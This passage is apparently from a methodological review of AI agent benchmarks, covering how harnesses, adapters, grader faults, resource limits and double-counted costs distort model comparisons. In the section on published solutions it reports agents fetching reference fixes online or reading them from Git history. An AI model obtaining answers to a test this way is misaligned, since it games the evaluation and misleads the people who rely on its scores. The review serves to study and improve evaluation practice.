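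The coding result has a weaker check because *Meta-Harness* searched on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks that it used for the final score, as *TransHarness* (2026) points out. When *TransHarness* applied the method to a separate set of tasks, performance improved on that set but fell on another coding benchmark, DeepSWE v1.1. *Agentic Harness Engineering* found similar overfitting in two rival methods, which both scored below the starting harness on SWE-bench Verified after learning from Terminal-Bench runs.

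*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had each model improve its own harness by studying its failures, proposing small changes and testing them. Success rates rose for all three models on all three benchmarks, including on tasks whose records the model never saw. On those tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, MiniMax M2.5's success rate rose from 40.5% to 61.9%. But the procedure kept a change only if it lowered neither the score on those tasks nor the score on the tasks the model had studied, so both scores affected which harness was chosen. When scores are noisy, a rule like that tends to produce apparent gains even if a change does nothing.

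*Self-Harness* began with a minimal harness, so much of its search may have gone into rediscovering what commercial harnesses already do. The nine gains are therefore better evidence of how much a bare harness limits a model's performance than of how much Claude Code or Codex could still improve.

### Harnesses that models write for themselves

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models write harnesses. Nine models each rewrote a harness for another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, starting from a simple loop with only a command line. The nine models could see graded results on 160 practice tasks. Huang and colleagues then froze each harness and tested it on 448 other tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 29.7 in the original harness, 46.3 in the one written by GPT-5.6 Sol, and 47.5 in a combination of harnesses built by people.

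About four-fifths of this gain came from search tasks, where the score rose from 11.7 to 44.5. The original harness had no tools for searching the web, and GPT-5.6 Sol built some. Scores rose by 11.0 on general agent tasks and by only 3.2 on office tasks. Huang and colleagues had also picked tasks on which better harnesses score higher, so a typical benchmark would probably show smaller gains. They ran each experiment only once.

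The 16.6 extra points are evidence of GPT-5.6 Sol's engineering skill. DeepSeek-V4-Flash didn't change. In the terms used earlier, its row contains its score with every possible harness, so the row included 46.3 before anyone wrote the harness that produces that score.

Credit is harder to assign when a model writes the harness it then uses. GLM-5.2 raised its own score from 38.0 to 48.4 this way, and scored 42.7 in a harness that Qwen3.7-Max wrote for it. GLM-5.2 also wrote better harnesses than Qwen3.7-Max for the two other models in the comparison, so its advantage may not come from understanding its own weaknesses. The advantage was largest when GLM-5.2 wrote for itself (5.7 points, compared with 2.0 and 1.3), but these are single runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

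One could reasonably credit GLM-5.2 with the extra 10.4 points, because it wrote the improvements itself, and people get credit for work they do with notes and tools they made themselves. But the finished harness is ordinary software that other models can use. If another model gained just as much from it, giving it only to GLM-5.2 would make a comparison as unfair as any other with unequal harnesses.

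To compare two models, an evaluator could give each the same starting harness, practice tasks and budget, let each improve the harness, and score the results. Any difference in scores would then come from the models, apart from chance. But the scores would reflect both skill at the tasks and skill at building tools, and they would still depend on the harness each model used to do the rewriting. In *Evo-Bench*, the models did this in a fixed harness modeled on Claude Code, which may have suited some of the nine models better than others.

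## Errors in the evaluation apparatus that look like capability

Experiments on models and harnesses rely on the evaluation runner treating every run alike. If a run crashes because it runs out of memory, or the grader skips it, the runner usually records a zero, as it would for a wrong answer. When such faults affect one model or harness more than another, they look like a difference in capability.

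### Memory, time and shared machines

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) showed that the setup of the machines can by itself shift a coding agent's score, according to *Benchmarks as Software*. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, measured how much the limits matter on Terminal-Bench 2.0. They ran 13 models in one harness, five times each, both with the benchmark's memory and time limits and without them. These are six of the models:

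| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1% | 80.7% | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | 68.8% | 73.7% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

GPT-5.3 scored 1.1 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 with the limits and 2.5 points lower without them. Each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so neither lead is clear, but a company could truthfully advertise either one.

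Most of the gains came from a few tasks that repeatedly timed out. Some of the lost time was unrelated to the agent's work, because slow responses from the model's servers count against the time limit, as do slow downloads when several tasks share a machine's network connection. A model can therefore lose points because its servers were busy during the test.

Extra resources can raise a score by keeping correct work from crashing, which removes an error. They can also raise it by letting an agent use slower or more wasteful methods, which makes the task easier. *Benchmarks as Software* uses each task's reference solution to set a minimum. On some Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, the reference solution, the tests or the agents ran into the memory or disk limit. For version 2.1, the auditors raised the limits so that the reference solution and the tests had at least 1.5 times the resources they needed.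 Setting a limit above that minimum is a decision about how hard the task should be.

For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that didn't affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach. This removes most of the noise from timeouts, but the score no longer rewards speed.

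Evaluators don't all use the same limits for the same benchmark. On SWE-bench Pro, CAIS allowed 100 minutes per task, while the *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives a limit of 4.5 hours. Stated limits also may not be enforced. *AOS-Bench* (2026) lists 8 GiB of memory for each container, but the containers could exceed it.

Time limits don't always affect scores much. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), 4.5% of Claude Code's runs reached the five-hour limit. These runs averaged 22.0 out of 100, compared with 40.1 for the rest. If they had scored as well as the others, Claude Code's overall average would have risen by only 0.8 points.

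### Episodes that the grader skipped

Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced a 13-point gap between two harnesses on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to missing grades. The leaderboard had run nine models on τ-bench Airline, where an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. It used two harnesses, Tool-Calling, which was written for this benchmark, and the general-purpose Generalist. The Generalist scored lower on the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the booking database, so using a general-purpose harness seemed to lower accuracy a lot.

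The gap arose in four steps:

1. τ-bench grades an episode only when it formally ends. This happens when the agent calls a closing tool, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal.
2. The Generalist runs its own loop until it has finished, sends the customer a last message and exits.
3. The simulated customer usually doesn't answer that message with a stop signal, so the episode never formally ends and the grader never checks the database.
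4. The leaderboard stores a reward of zero, which looks like a failure.

The grader checked 98% of the Tool-Calling agent's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's. Liu replayed the recorded actions from the ungraded episodes and applied the benchmark's own grading rule, without running any agent again. The Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap with the Tool-Calling agent.

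Most of the gain came from tasks whose correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing could pass. Tool-Calling also gets credit for such episodes, so the comparison is fair, but 43% may overstate what the agents achieved. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's success rate rose only from 28% to 33%. In every newly passed episode on these tasks, the agent had made the required change.

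The missing grades also distorted comparisons between models. For four of the models, the results were as follows:

| Model | Tool-Calling, all graded | Generalist, published | Generalist, all graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |

When every episode is graded, DeepSeek-V3 goes from 3 points behind GPT-4.1 in the Generalist to 10 points ahead. The fault also exaggerated the model-harness interaction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads o4-mini by 8 points in Tool-Calling, and its published lead in the Generalist was 34 points, an interaction contrast of 26. Grading every episode reduces the Generalist lead to 22 points and the contrast to 14. Each percentage is based on only 41 to 82 episodes, so chance could account for some of the remaining contrast.

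Hardy and colleagues used this leaderboard's records, so some of the model-harness variance they found on τ-bench Airline may come from missing grades. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the fault and added a warning, but had not changed the scores as of November 3, 2026.

### Failed calls and lost runs

A failed call to the model can also look like a bad decision. *MANGO Arena* (2026) tests agents in a simulated supply chain. In the first round, 22 of 288 calls to a DeepSeek model failed, as did 8 calls to a model called Luna. The software treated each failed call as an order for zero goods and recorded a rule violation.

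Luna's calls failed because the runner exceeded a limit of 20 requests per minute, and they stopped failing once it stayed within the limit. In the second round, seven DeepSeek calls still failed because the model used its whole output allowance on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer. Unlike Luna's failures, these could reasonably count against the model.

Evaluators handle lost runs in different ways. *SWE-Residual* (2026) restarts runs interrupted by infrastructure faults. *InfraDev* (2026) excludes such faults from the score and counts them separately. It gives zero for a missing or empty repair, however, because excluding those would reward models that give up. Gupta and colleagues count every failure against the system, including infrastructure failures.

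How an evaluator counts crashed runs can change a score considerably. Suppose a system passes 60 of 100 tasks and loses 10 to crashes. Its score is 60% if the crashes count as failures and 67% if the evaluator excludes them. If all 10 lost runs would have passed, the score without crashes would have been 70%. Excluding crashes is safe only if they are unrelated to how well the agent was doing, which is not the case when an agent causes a crash by filling the memory with a badly written program.

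### Doubled costs and misread files

Liu found that the same leaderboard had counted some costs twice. The software recorded a model call once in a wrapper and again in the provider's own code. Both records contained the same response and token count, and the leaderboard added the two counts together. Of 134 runs with logs, 70 had exactly double the true token count and 46 had the correct count. The leaderboard lists one run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, though it cost $74.99.

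The cost error distorted comparisons between systems because it depended on the harness and the model's provider, whereas doubling every cost would have left those comparisons intact. On SciCode, one harness had correct costs in all ten runs, while most runs in the other two had costs roughly double the correct amount. A reader would have thought those two harnesses much more expensive than they were.

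Another fault appeared when Liu regraded saved runs with newer software for τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Some telecom runs used a "solo" mode, in which the agent works without a simulated customer. The new software recognized this mode by checking for one specific agent name. Four files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the software rebuilt the test environment without the customer's tools. Each replayed call to those tools failed, but the software only printed warnings and continued. Scores for the four files fell by 59 to 82 points.

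Fixing grading errors can change a benchmark's rankings. A τ²-bench release that corrected errors in the grading of its banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth, although the model's answers hadn't changed. According to the release, old and new scores are not comparable.

### Adapters between harness and benchmark

A general-purpose harness needs an adapter, code that passes it the task and collects its answer in the form the benchmark expects. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, tested two adapters for the harness OpenClaw, using the model GLM 5.1 on 350 programming tasks. With the minimal adapter, the system solved 19.3% of the tasks. With the full adapter, it solved 71.2%. Both figures are averages of three runs. (Liu and Han quote 19.1% and 73.4%, probably from an earlier version.)

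The minimal adapter required the model to write its repair as a patch, a text file that lists changed lines in a strict format. A wrong line number or a missing line break can make a patch unusable, and 69.1% of the patches could not be applied. The full adapter let the model edit the files directly, and the runner then generated a patch from the edits. Fewer than 1.5% of those patches failed to apply.

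The format explains most of the difference. With the minimal adapter, 30.9% of the patches could be applied and 19.3% of all tasks were solved, so about 62% of the usable patches were correct. If the unusable patches had been correct as often, the score would have been about 62%, which accounts for 43 of the 52 points. The usable patches may have come from easier tasks, in which case the format explains somewhat less of the difference.

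With the same model, the Hermes Agent harness solved 73.1% of the tasks. Someone who connected OpenClaw through the minimal adapter would have measured a 54-point gap between the two harnesses instead of a 2-point gap.

### Published solutions within reach

In early runs with internet access, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts (71%), while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Among the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. These groups may differ in other ways, so the 25-point difference isn't a reliable estimate of how much fetching the fix helped. But comparing the models' scores would have partly measured how often each one looked up the answer. Liu and Han discarded the results and blocked the network instead of relying on the prompt to keep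 agents offline.

An agent without network access can still find the answer if it is already in the container. The public containers for SWE-bench Pro keep later versions of the code, including the fix, in the project's Git history. When Gupta and colleagues removed these later versions, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.5% to 50.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 53.7% to 50.0%, which shrank Opus's lead from 3.8 points to 0.6. GPT-5.4 lost 3.3 points, while the other models' scores changed little.

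A harness can make this problem worse. When Gupta and colleagues added an instruction to inspect the Git history, Qwen3-Coder Next scored 21 points higher than when they removed the later versions from that history. An evaluator who didn't know about the leak might have attributed the gain to a better prompt.

Zheng and colleagues found the same leak in a benchmark covering several programming languages. They ran eight models in OpenClaw before and after removing the later versions. None scored higher afterwards, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 points.

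### When the harness does the work and the grader checks the form

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes two faults in ComtradeBench that hid each other. In this benchmark, an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable service, removes duplicates and submits the result. On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

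In one evaluation, the harness retried failed downloads, removed the duplicates and submitted the records, so the models had almost nothing to decide. The grader checked the form of the submission and the agent's own description of it, but never compared the records with the correct ones. It gave an invented set of records the same score as the correct set, 0.987 out of 1.

To separate the faults, the study tested seven models on one task with each combination of old and new harness and grader:

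| | Original grader | Grader that checks the records |
|---|---|---|
| Harness does the work | All models 0.987 | All models 1.000 |
| Model does the work | 0.000 to 0.948 | 0.000 to 1.000 |

Changing only the grader left all the models tied, because the harness still produced the same correct records for each one. Changing only the harness separated the models, but the original grader scored them inaccurately, giving Llama 3.3 70B 0.523 for entirely wrong records and GPT-5 0.768 for perfect ones. With both changes, four models scored 1.000, GPT-4o scored 0.400 and two models scored zero.

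This is an extreme case, with five attempts per model in each combination. The new harness also required the models to write out all the records themselves, which the weakest ones couldn't do. Their scores of zero therefore don't measure only how well they handle an unreliable service.

The τ-bench grader passed a similar check. It accepted a successful run and rejected copies of that run with a wrong booking or answer. Its grading rule works, but Liu found that the rule often didn't run.

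In the study's small τ-bench test, described earlier, the harness accounted for 2.9% of the variance in results and the model for 0.8%. With 180 attempts, chance alone could account for about 1.7% for the harness, which had four levels, and 1.1% for the model, which had three. The test is therefore weak evidence that the harness matters more than the model.

A grader can also reject correct work. One Terminal-Bench 2.0 task had an unstated requirement that the agent leave a database file unchanged, byte for byte. After repairs to the tests, pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to over 50%. Across the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained more than most systems and climbed three places, while the two weakest systems scored slightly lower. Faulty tests on hard tasks lower the scores of strong systems most, because weak systems would usually fail those tasks anyway.

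### Checks that expose these faults

| Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|
| The grader skips episodes | Report the share of episodes graded for each system |
| Runs crash, time out or lose calls | Count each kind of failure separately, and give the score with and without infrastructure failures |
| Limits are too tight | Run the reference solution and tests under the same limits |
| The adapter garbles answers | Count the answers that the grader can't read or apply |
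| The grader has changed | Name the grader and task versions, and publish scores from before and after any regrading |
| Agents can find the solution | Block the network, delete later versions of the code, and search the logs for lookups |
| Costs are counted twice | Count each model response once |
| The grader rewards form | Submit empty and invented answers |
| The harness does the work | Run the harness with a simple script in place of the model |

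Evaluators should also recalculate reported scores from the results of individual tasks. This catches arithmetic errors, but it would have missed the ungraded τ-bench episodes, because their zeros were already in the task results. To find those episodes, Liu had to work out from the logs which ones the grader had checked. This was easy to get wrong, and Liu later published a correction because the first audit had missed 73 graded episodes.

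Version numbers can show which results are still comparable. Terminal-Bench now changes the first number when evaluators must rerun the agents, for example because the tasks or resource limits have changed. The second number changes when evaluators only need to regrade saved runs, and the third changes when old results remain valid.

Reading transcripts can reveal faults that aggregate scores hide, but the transcripts may also be wrong. The τ-bench runner grades an episode by carrying out the correct actions in the same environment, and the leaderboard saved those actions as the agent's. This affected 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, yet the record showed the complete correct solution. Logs therefore need to label each action as the agent's, the simulated customer's or the grader's.

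Language models can help find these errors. The audit system from *Benchmarks as Software* flagged 14 of 34 tasks in an early version of the Harbor-Index, and human reviewers confirmed faults in 12. But the system missed other faults, including a wrong reference answer, so people still need to check the tasks it passes.

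## When a leaderboard can compare models from different laboratories

A leaderboard can run every laboratory's model in the same harness, run each in its own, accept whatever systems people submit, or test each model in several harnesses. These protocols measure different things, and people can game all of them.

| Protocol | What it estimates | Whom it favors | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
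| One reference harness | Performance in that harness | Models trained with similar tools | Train the model in the reference harness |
| Native harnesses | The difference between two products | Laboratories with good harness engineers | Tune the harness to the benchmark |
| Best submitted system | The best result anyone has found so far | Models that many outside teams build on | Run often and submit the best run |
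| Crossed design | Average performance over a set of harnesses, and the interaction | Models that suit most of the set | Choose the set to suit one model |

### One harness for every model

Models were rarely compared in the same harness before *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for earlier results on nine benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had tested at least four of the models on their list in the same harness. They then ran nine models on the nine benchmarks, which took 21,730 attempts and cost about $40,000.

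Three of the benchmarks had two usable harnesses in those first runs. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better in Browser-Use, which automates a web browser, and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. An evaluator who chose only one of these harnesses as the reference would have favored one company's models, perhaps without knowing it.

Even with a shared harness, scores can differ for reasons other than capability. One benchmark required a blank answer when agents couldn't find the information, while the harness required an answer and a flag set to "false". Some models then returned an explanation as their answer, which lowered their scores. Kapoor and colleagues also found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice, and that resellers may serve a compressed version under the same name.

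Terminal-Bench 2.0's reference harness is Terminus-2. The summary page *Terminal-Bench 2.0* reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% in that harness over five attempts at each of the 89 tasks, at maximum effort, with a million tokens per task and the benchmark's standard time limits. OpenAI's 75.1% for GPT-5.4 came from a specialized harness, so the 7-point gap was not measured in a single harness. In the Harbor runs, OpenAI's models scored 8.7 points higher on average in Codex than in Terminus-2. If the specialized harness helped GPT-5.4 similarly, the gap in Terminus-2 would be wider.

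Epoch AI recommends mini-SWE-agent as the reference harness for code repair. It is small, so it is easy to inspect and reproduce, but the experiments with command-line tools showed that it suits some models better than others. Its code is public, so a laboratory can train a model in it. When Thangarajah and colleagues trained a model in Claude Code, the model gained 10.0 points in that harness and 1.6 to 3.8 points in two others. A model trained in the reference harness might therefore score 6 to 8 points higher than an equally capable model trained in a different one.

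### Native harnesses and best submissions

Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of 70 research tasks, lists the harness used with each model. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.0% in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4% in Codex. Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3 tied at 7.1%, but Grok ran in its developer's own harness, Grok Build, while Kimi ran in Claude Code, which a competitor makes. The tie therefore compares a model and harness from the same company with a combination that neither Kimi's developer nor Claude Code's developer designed.

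A native harness may also run a model other than the one named on the leaderboard. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's classifiers screened prompts to Claude Fable 5, and Claude Code sent the flagged ones to the weaker Opus 4.8. This happened in 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials, according to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the model's system card. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 but doesn't have this fallback. A table in R&D World (2026) lists scores of 84.3% for Fable 5, 88.0% for Mythos 5, and 83.4% for GPT-5.5 in Codex. Anthropic's lead over GPT-5.5 is therefore 0.9 points with the fallback and 4.6 points without it.

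Excluding the affected tasks leaves a score that belongs to one model, but its competitors will have attempted a different set of tasks. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it noted that Fable 5.2's results on the Agents' Last Exam leaderboard left out nine tasks that had used a fallback model.

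When a leaderboard ranks models by their best submitted system, a model's rank depends on how many teams have tried it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nine harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, while most models had one. Teams can also raise a score by running the same system several times and submitting only the best run. If scores varied between runs as much as Liu and Han measured, single runs of an unchanged system on Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks would have a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and the best of ten runs would exceed the system's mean score by about 4.2 points on average. With five attempts per task in each run, the excess would fall to about 1.9 points.

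### SWE-Bench Pro V2

Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro in October 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 public tasks, leaving 642. Agents get 50 minutes per task and can reach only the model over the network. The runner then grades each agent's fix in a fresh container.

Dan and colleagues ran most Claude and GPT models in Claude Code or Codex, and ran Gemini, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent. Reasoning effort also varied, from "high" to "max". They report the model, effort and harness for every score and call the combination a system.

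To see how much the harness mattered, they ran three open-weight models in two more harnesses, Pi and OpenCode. Both have specialized tools for reading, searching and editing files, and neither has mini-SWE-agent's 30-second limit on each command. The last column below applies the earlier formula for rerun variation, using the average disagreement between harnesses as the rerun rate. This probably overstates the variation due to chance slightly, since the harnesses may cause some of that disagreement.

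| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread | Spread expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 points | about 1.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 points | about 0.9 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 points | about 1.6 |

The harness made no detectable difference for GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 did worse in Pi than in OpenCode (p = 0.03), but that is one of nine tests. A technical fault also made Kimi fail five tasks in Pi and two in OpenCode, which explains three tasks of the 11-task gap. Only Inkling shows a clear harness effect. On the 51 hardest tasks, it solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode. The other two models score so close to 100% that a better harness could raise their scores only slightly.

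The main table does not show whether Kimi K3 or GPT-6 Astra is the more capable model. Kimi K3 in mini-SWE-agent leads GPT-6 Astra in Codex by 0.6 points, but Kimi K3's own score varies by more than that across harnesses. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leads Inkling by 9.5 points, and would still lead by 7.8 if Inkling had run in OpenCode. That gap probably reflects a difference between the models, unless Claude Code raises scores much more than OpenCode does.

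The check can't show how much Claude Code and Codex help their own companies' models, because it included none of those models. Dan and colleagues had run Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 in both mini-SWE-agent and the native harnesses while looking for faulty tasks, but their results table lists only the native runs for these models. Publishing both sets of results would have taken little extra work and helped readers compare the two halves of the leaderboard.

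### The argument for disclosing the harness

Zhang and colleagues argue that scores on long tasks can't support comparisons between models unless evaluators disclose the harness. Nobody disputes their premise that the model and harness together produce every score. They add that evaluators rarely disclose the harness and almost never hold it constant. Kapoor and colleagues found few like-for-like results, which supports this claim. Marie (2026) offers further support in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complaining that the major releases of early September 2026 came with very little information about harnesses, prompts or tools.

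Zhang and colleagues then treat the harness as the controller in a feedback loop and define three quantities: stability (whether the agent keeps making progress toward its goal), context drift (how fast relevant information drops out of the prompt), and control lag (how many steps pass between the harness detecting an error and the model receiving a correction). They argue that all three are properties of the harness, so a better model can't compensate for a bad harness. Control lag fits that description, but stability also depends on how well the model recovers from errors. Their experiment measured none of the three.

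They rely partly on public leaderboards to support their central claim that the harness often matters more than the choice between similar leading models. On the Princeton leaderboard, for example, moving from SWE-agent to the Generalist harness cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified Mini from 68% to 34%, and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. But Kapoor and colleagues found that the Generalist did worse in 11 of 12 such comparisons on that benchmark. The drops therefore show how much a poor harness can lower a score, but are weak evidence about the choice between two good ones.

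Zhang and colleagues also ran a crossed experiment with three models in three harnesses, and two runs of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in each combination:

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The average variance across harnesses is 7.8 times the average variance across models. When the variance in these nine scores is split into separate effects, the harness accounts for 88%, the model for 3% and their interaction for 9%. By contrast, Bulut attributed 88% of the variance in Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores to the model and 8% to the harness.

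The choice of models and harnesses explains much of the contrast. Zhang and colleagues picked models that scored within 0.8 points of each other on a coding leaderboard, but designed the harnesses to differ. The minimal harness never shortens the record or retries a failed tool call, while the full harness checks the model's work at every step and can return to an earlier state. Excluding the minimal harness lowers the ratio from 7.8 to 3.3.

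They also argue that the interaction is too large for one harness to give a stable ranking, because the order of two models changed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. But if the three models were equally good, chance would produce 4.5 changes on average. Another of their examples is a search tool that added 2.1 to 2.2 points to each model on SWE-bench Pro and reversed the order of two of them. Such similar gains can reverse the order only if the two models were almost tied or only one of them got the tool.

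The experiment's reruns are also surprisingly consistent. The two scores for each combination differ by at most one point, though the variation Liu and Han measured would typically produce a difference of 3 or 4. Either these systems were unusually stable or the two runs weren't fully independent.

The SWE-Bench Pro V2 check nearly meets the condition that Zhang and colleagues set for refuting the claim. Their method gives it a ratio of about 0.2, instead of 7.8. Even without Inkling, which they could argue is too weak to be comparable, the ratio is only about 0.8, and much of what remains is noise. Liu and Han's reruns also count against the claim for established coding harnesses, while the large gaps in *Harness-Bench* support it for general-purpose agents. The claim seems to hold when harnesses differ greatly in quality or suitability, but not for good coding harnesses in general.

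Disclosing the harness matters even if it accounts for only a small share of the total variance in scores, because a harness effect of 3 points is enough to undermine a comparison between two models that are 3 points apart. Zhang and colleagues propose a "harness card" with seven headings: execution limits, tools, context, scheduling, logging, verification and permissions. Readers can see from the cards that two harnesses differed, but not how much the difference changed the scores, so Zhang and colleagues also ask evaluators to hold the harness fixed or vary it deliberately.

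### Reading a release table

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has unusually full footnotes. They state that scores are "the maximum at any effort" and that GPT models ran in OpenAI's research environment or through its public interface. The table doesn't show which effort setting produced each score. If a model performed equally well at five settings and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 2.3 points too high on average.

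These are twelve of the rows, with the best score listed for another company's model. Higher is better except in the safety row.

| Row | GPT-6 Astra | Best other model | Disclosed about the setup | Can the gap be credited to the models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 55.5% (Opus 5) | No harness or budget | No |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | 70.2% (Opus 5) | Version and subset; the benchmark's authors ran Claude | No |
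| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 31.4% (Fable 5.1) | No harness or budget | Unclear |
| BenchCAD | 95.9% | 84.3% (Fable 5.1) | Claude's scores reflect three changes to the test | No |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% (Fable 5.1) | No harness or budget | No |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | 73.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | No harness or budget | No |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 53.5% (Fable 5) | Extra instructions for Astra | No |
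| Terminal-Bench-Science | 64.6% | 52.6% (Fable 5.1) | No harness or budget | Unclear |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.4% (Mythos, listed as Fable 5.1) | No time limit for OpenAI's models | Unclear |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 30.2% (Opus 5) | OpenAI's harness, with two settings changed | The lead, but not its size |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 65.7 (Fable 5.1) | Outside tester | Probably |
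| Computer-use safety | 2.4% | 9.5% (Fable 5.1) | One generic harness | Mostly |

None of these rows includes the number of attempts. The 64.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science is presumably an average over several attempts, because a single attempt at each of the 70 tasks would give 64.3% with 45 successes and 65.7% with 46. With one attempt per task, the 12-point lead would have a margin of error of about 16 points. More attempts and a paired comparison would shrink that margin, but a reader can't tell by how much.

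Some rows also combine scores from different evaluators. On AutomationBench, OpenAI's figures for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 match those in the Anthropic table that Vellum reproduces, but GPT-5.6 Sol has 18.1% in OpenAI's table and 19.6% in Anthropic's. Vellum adds that Fable 5 scored zero on this benchmark wherever its safeguards intervened, so its score reflects those safeguards as well as its capability.

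On FrontierCode, Astra was given extra instructions to avoid unnecessary test files and follow the project's conventions. OpenAI took them from a similar message in Codex and didn't optimize them for the test. They are still a co-intervention, because only Astra received them. Even with them, Astra scored no higher than Fable 5.

The computer-use safety row measures how often a model causes unwanted outcomes, and it comes closest to a fair test of models. OpenAI ran all the models in a generic harness, without the protections that Codex normally adds, and acknowledges that safeguards and computer tools still differed between providers. The benchmark is internal, so outsiders can't check whether its tasks favor OpenAI's models. But the test shows that a laboratory can run its competitors' models in a common harness.

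Comparisons between OpenAI's own models are more reliable. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3% and Astra 57.9%, and a change of harness alone would be unlikely to explain a 20-point gain. FrontierCode and ARC-AGI-3 are exceptions, because the footnotes give the changed setup only for Astra.

### A minimum design for a claim about models

To claim that model A is better than model B, an evaluator needs at least one harness that neither company built and both companies' native harnesses. Crossing the native harnesses is often possible, since Claude Code can run GLM and Kimi models. The expensive part, many tasks with repeated runs, can stay in the reference harness:

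| | Reference harness | A's native harness | B's native harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | All tasks, three runs | 200 tasks, two runs | 200 tasks, two runs |
| Model B | All tasks, three runs | 200 tasks, two runs | 200 tasks, two runs |

The evaluator should choose the 200 tasks at random before seeing any results. They should also alternate runs of the two models over the same days, so that an unannounced change by a provider or a slow server doesn't coincide with only one model's runs.

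Budgets for time, tokens, memory and processors should be the same in all six cells. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that machine setup alone can shift scores by more than the gap between top models. The evaluator should also report how many runs reached a limit. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs reached the 50-minute limit, but 65 of those still passed because the runner graded whatever repair existed at that point.

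A paired test compares the models task by task. The evaluator averages each model's results on a task over all its runs, subtracts one model's average from the other's, and resamples the tasks to get an interval for the mean difference. Suppose two models disagree on 26% of tasks and a rerun changes 13% of outcomes, as on Liu and Han's hard tasks. With 642 tasks, one run per model would detect a true gap of 5.6 points 80% of the time, and three runs per model would detect a gap of 4.6 points equally often. Detecting a 3-point gap would take about 1,500 tasks even with three runs.

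Reruns can't make up for a small number of tasks. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes Real-SWE, a benchmark of private company code in which eight systems attempted each of ten tasks eight times, for a total of 640 attempts. If a system's chance of success varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the choice of ten tasks alone gives its score a standard error of 11 points.

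**Disclosure** should cover everything on the harness card, plus the effort setting, the number of attempts, the versions of the tasks and runner, and what happens when a safeguard intervenes. Some of this can go in the model's label. For example, the testing company Artificial Analysis lists one model as "Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback)", which gives the effort setting and the treatment of blocked prompts.

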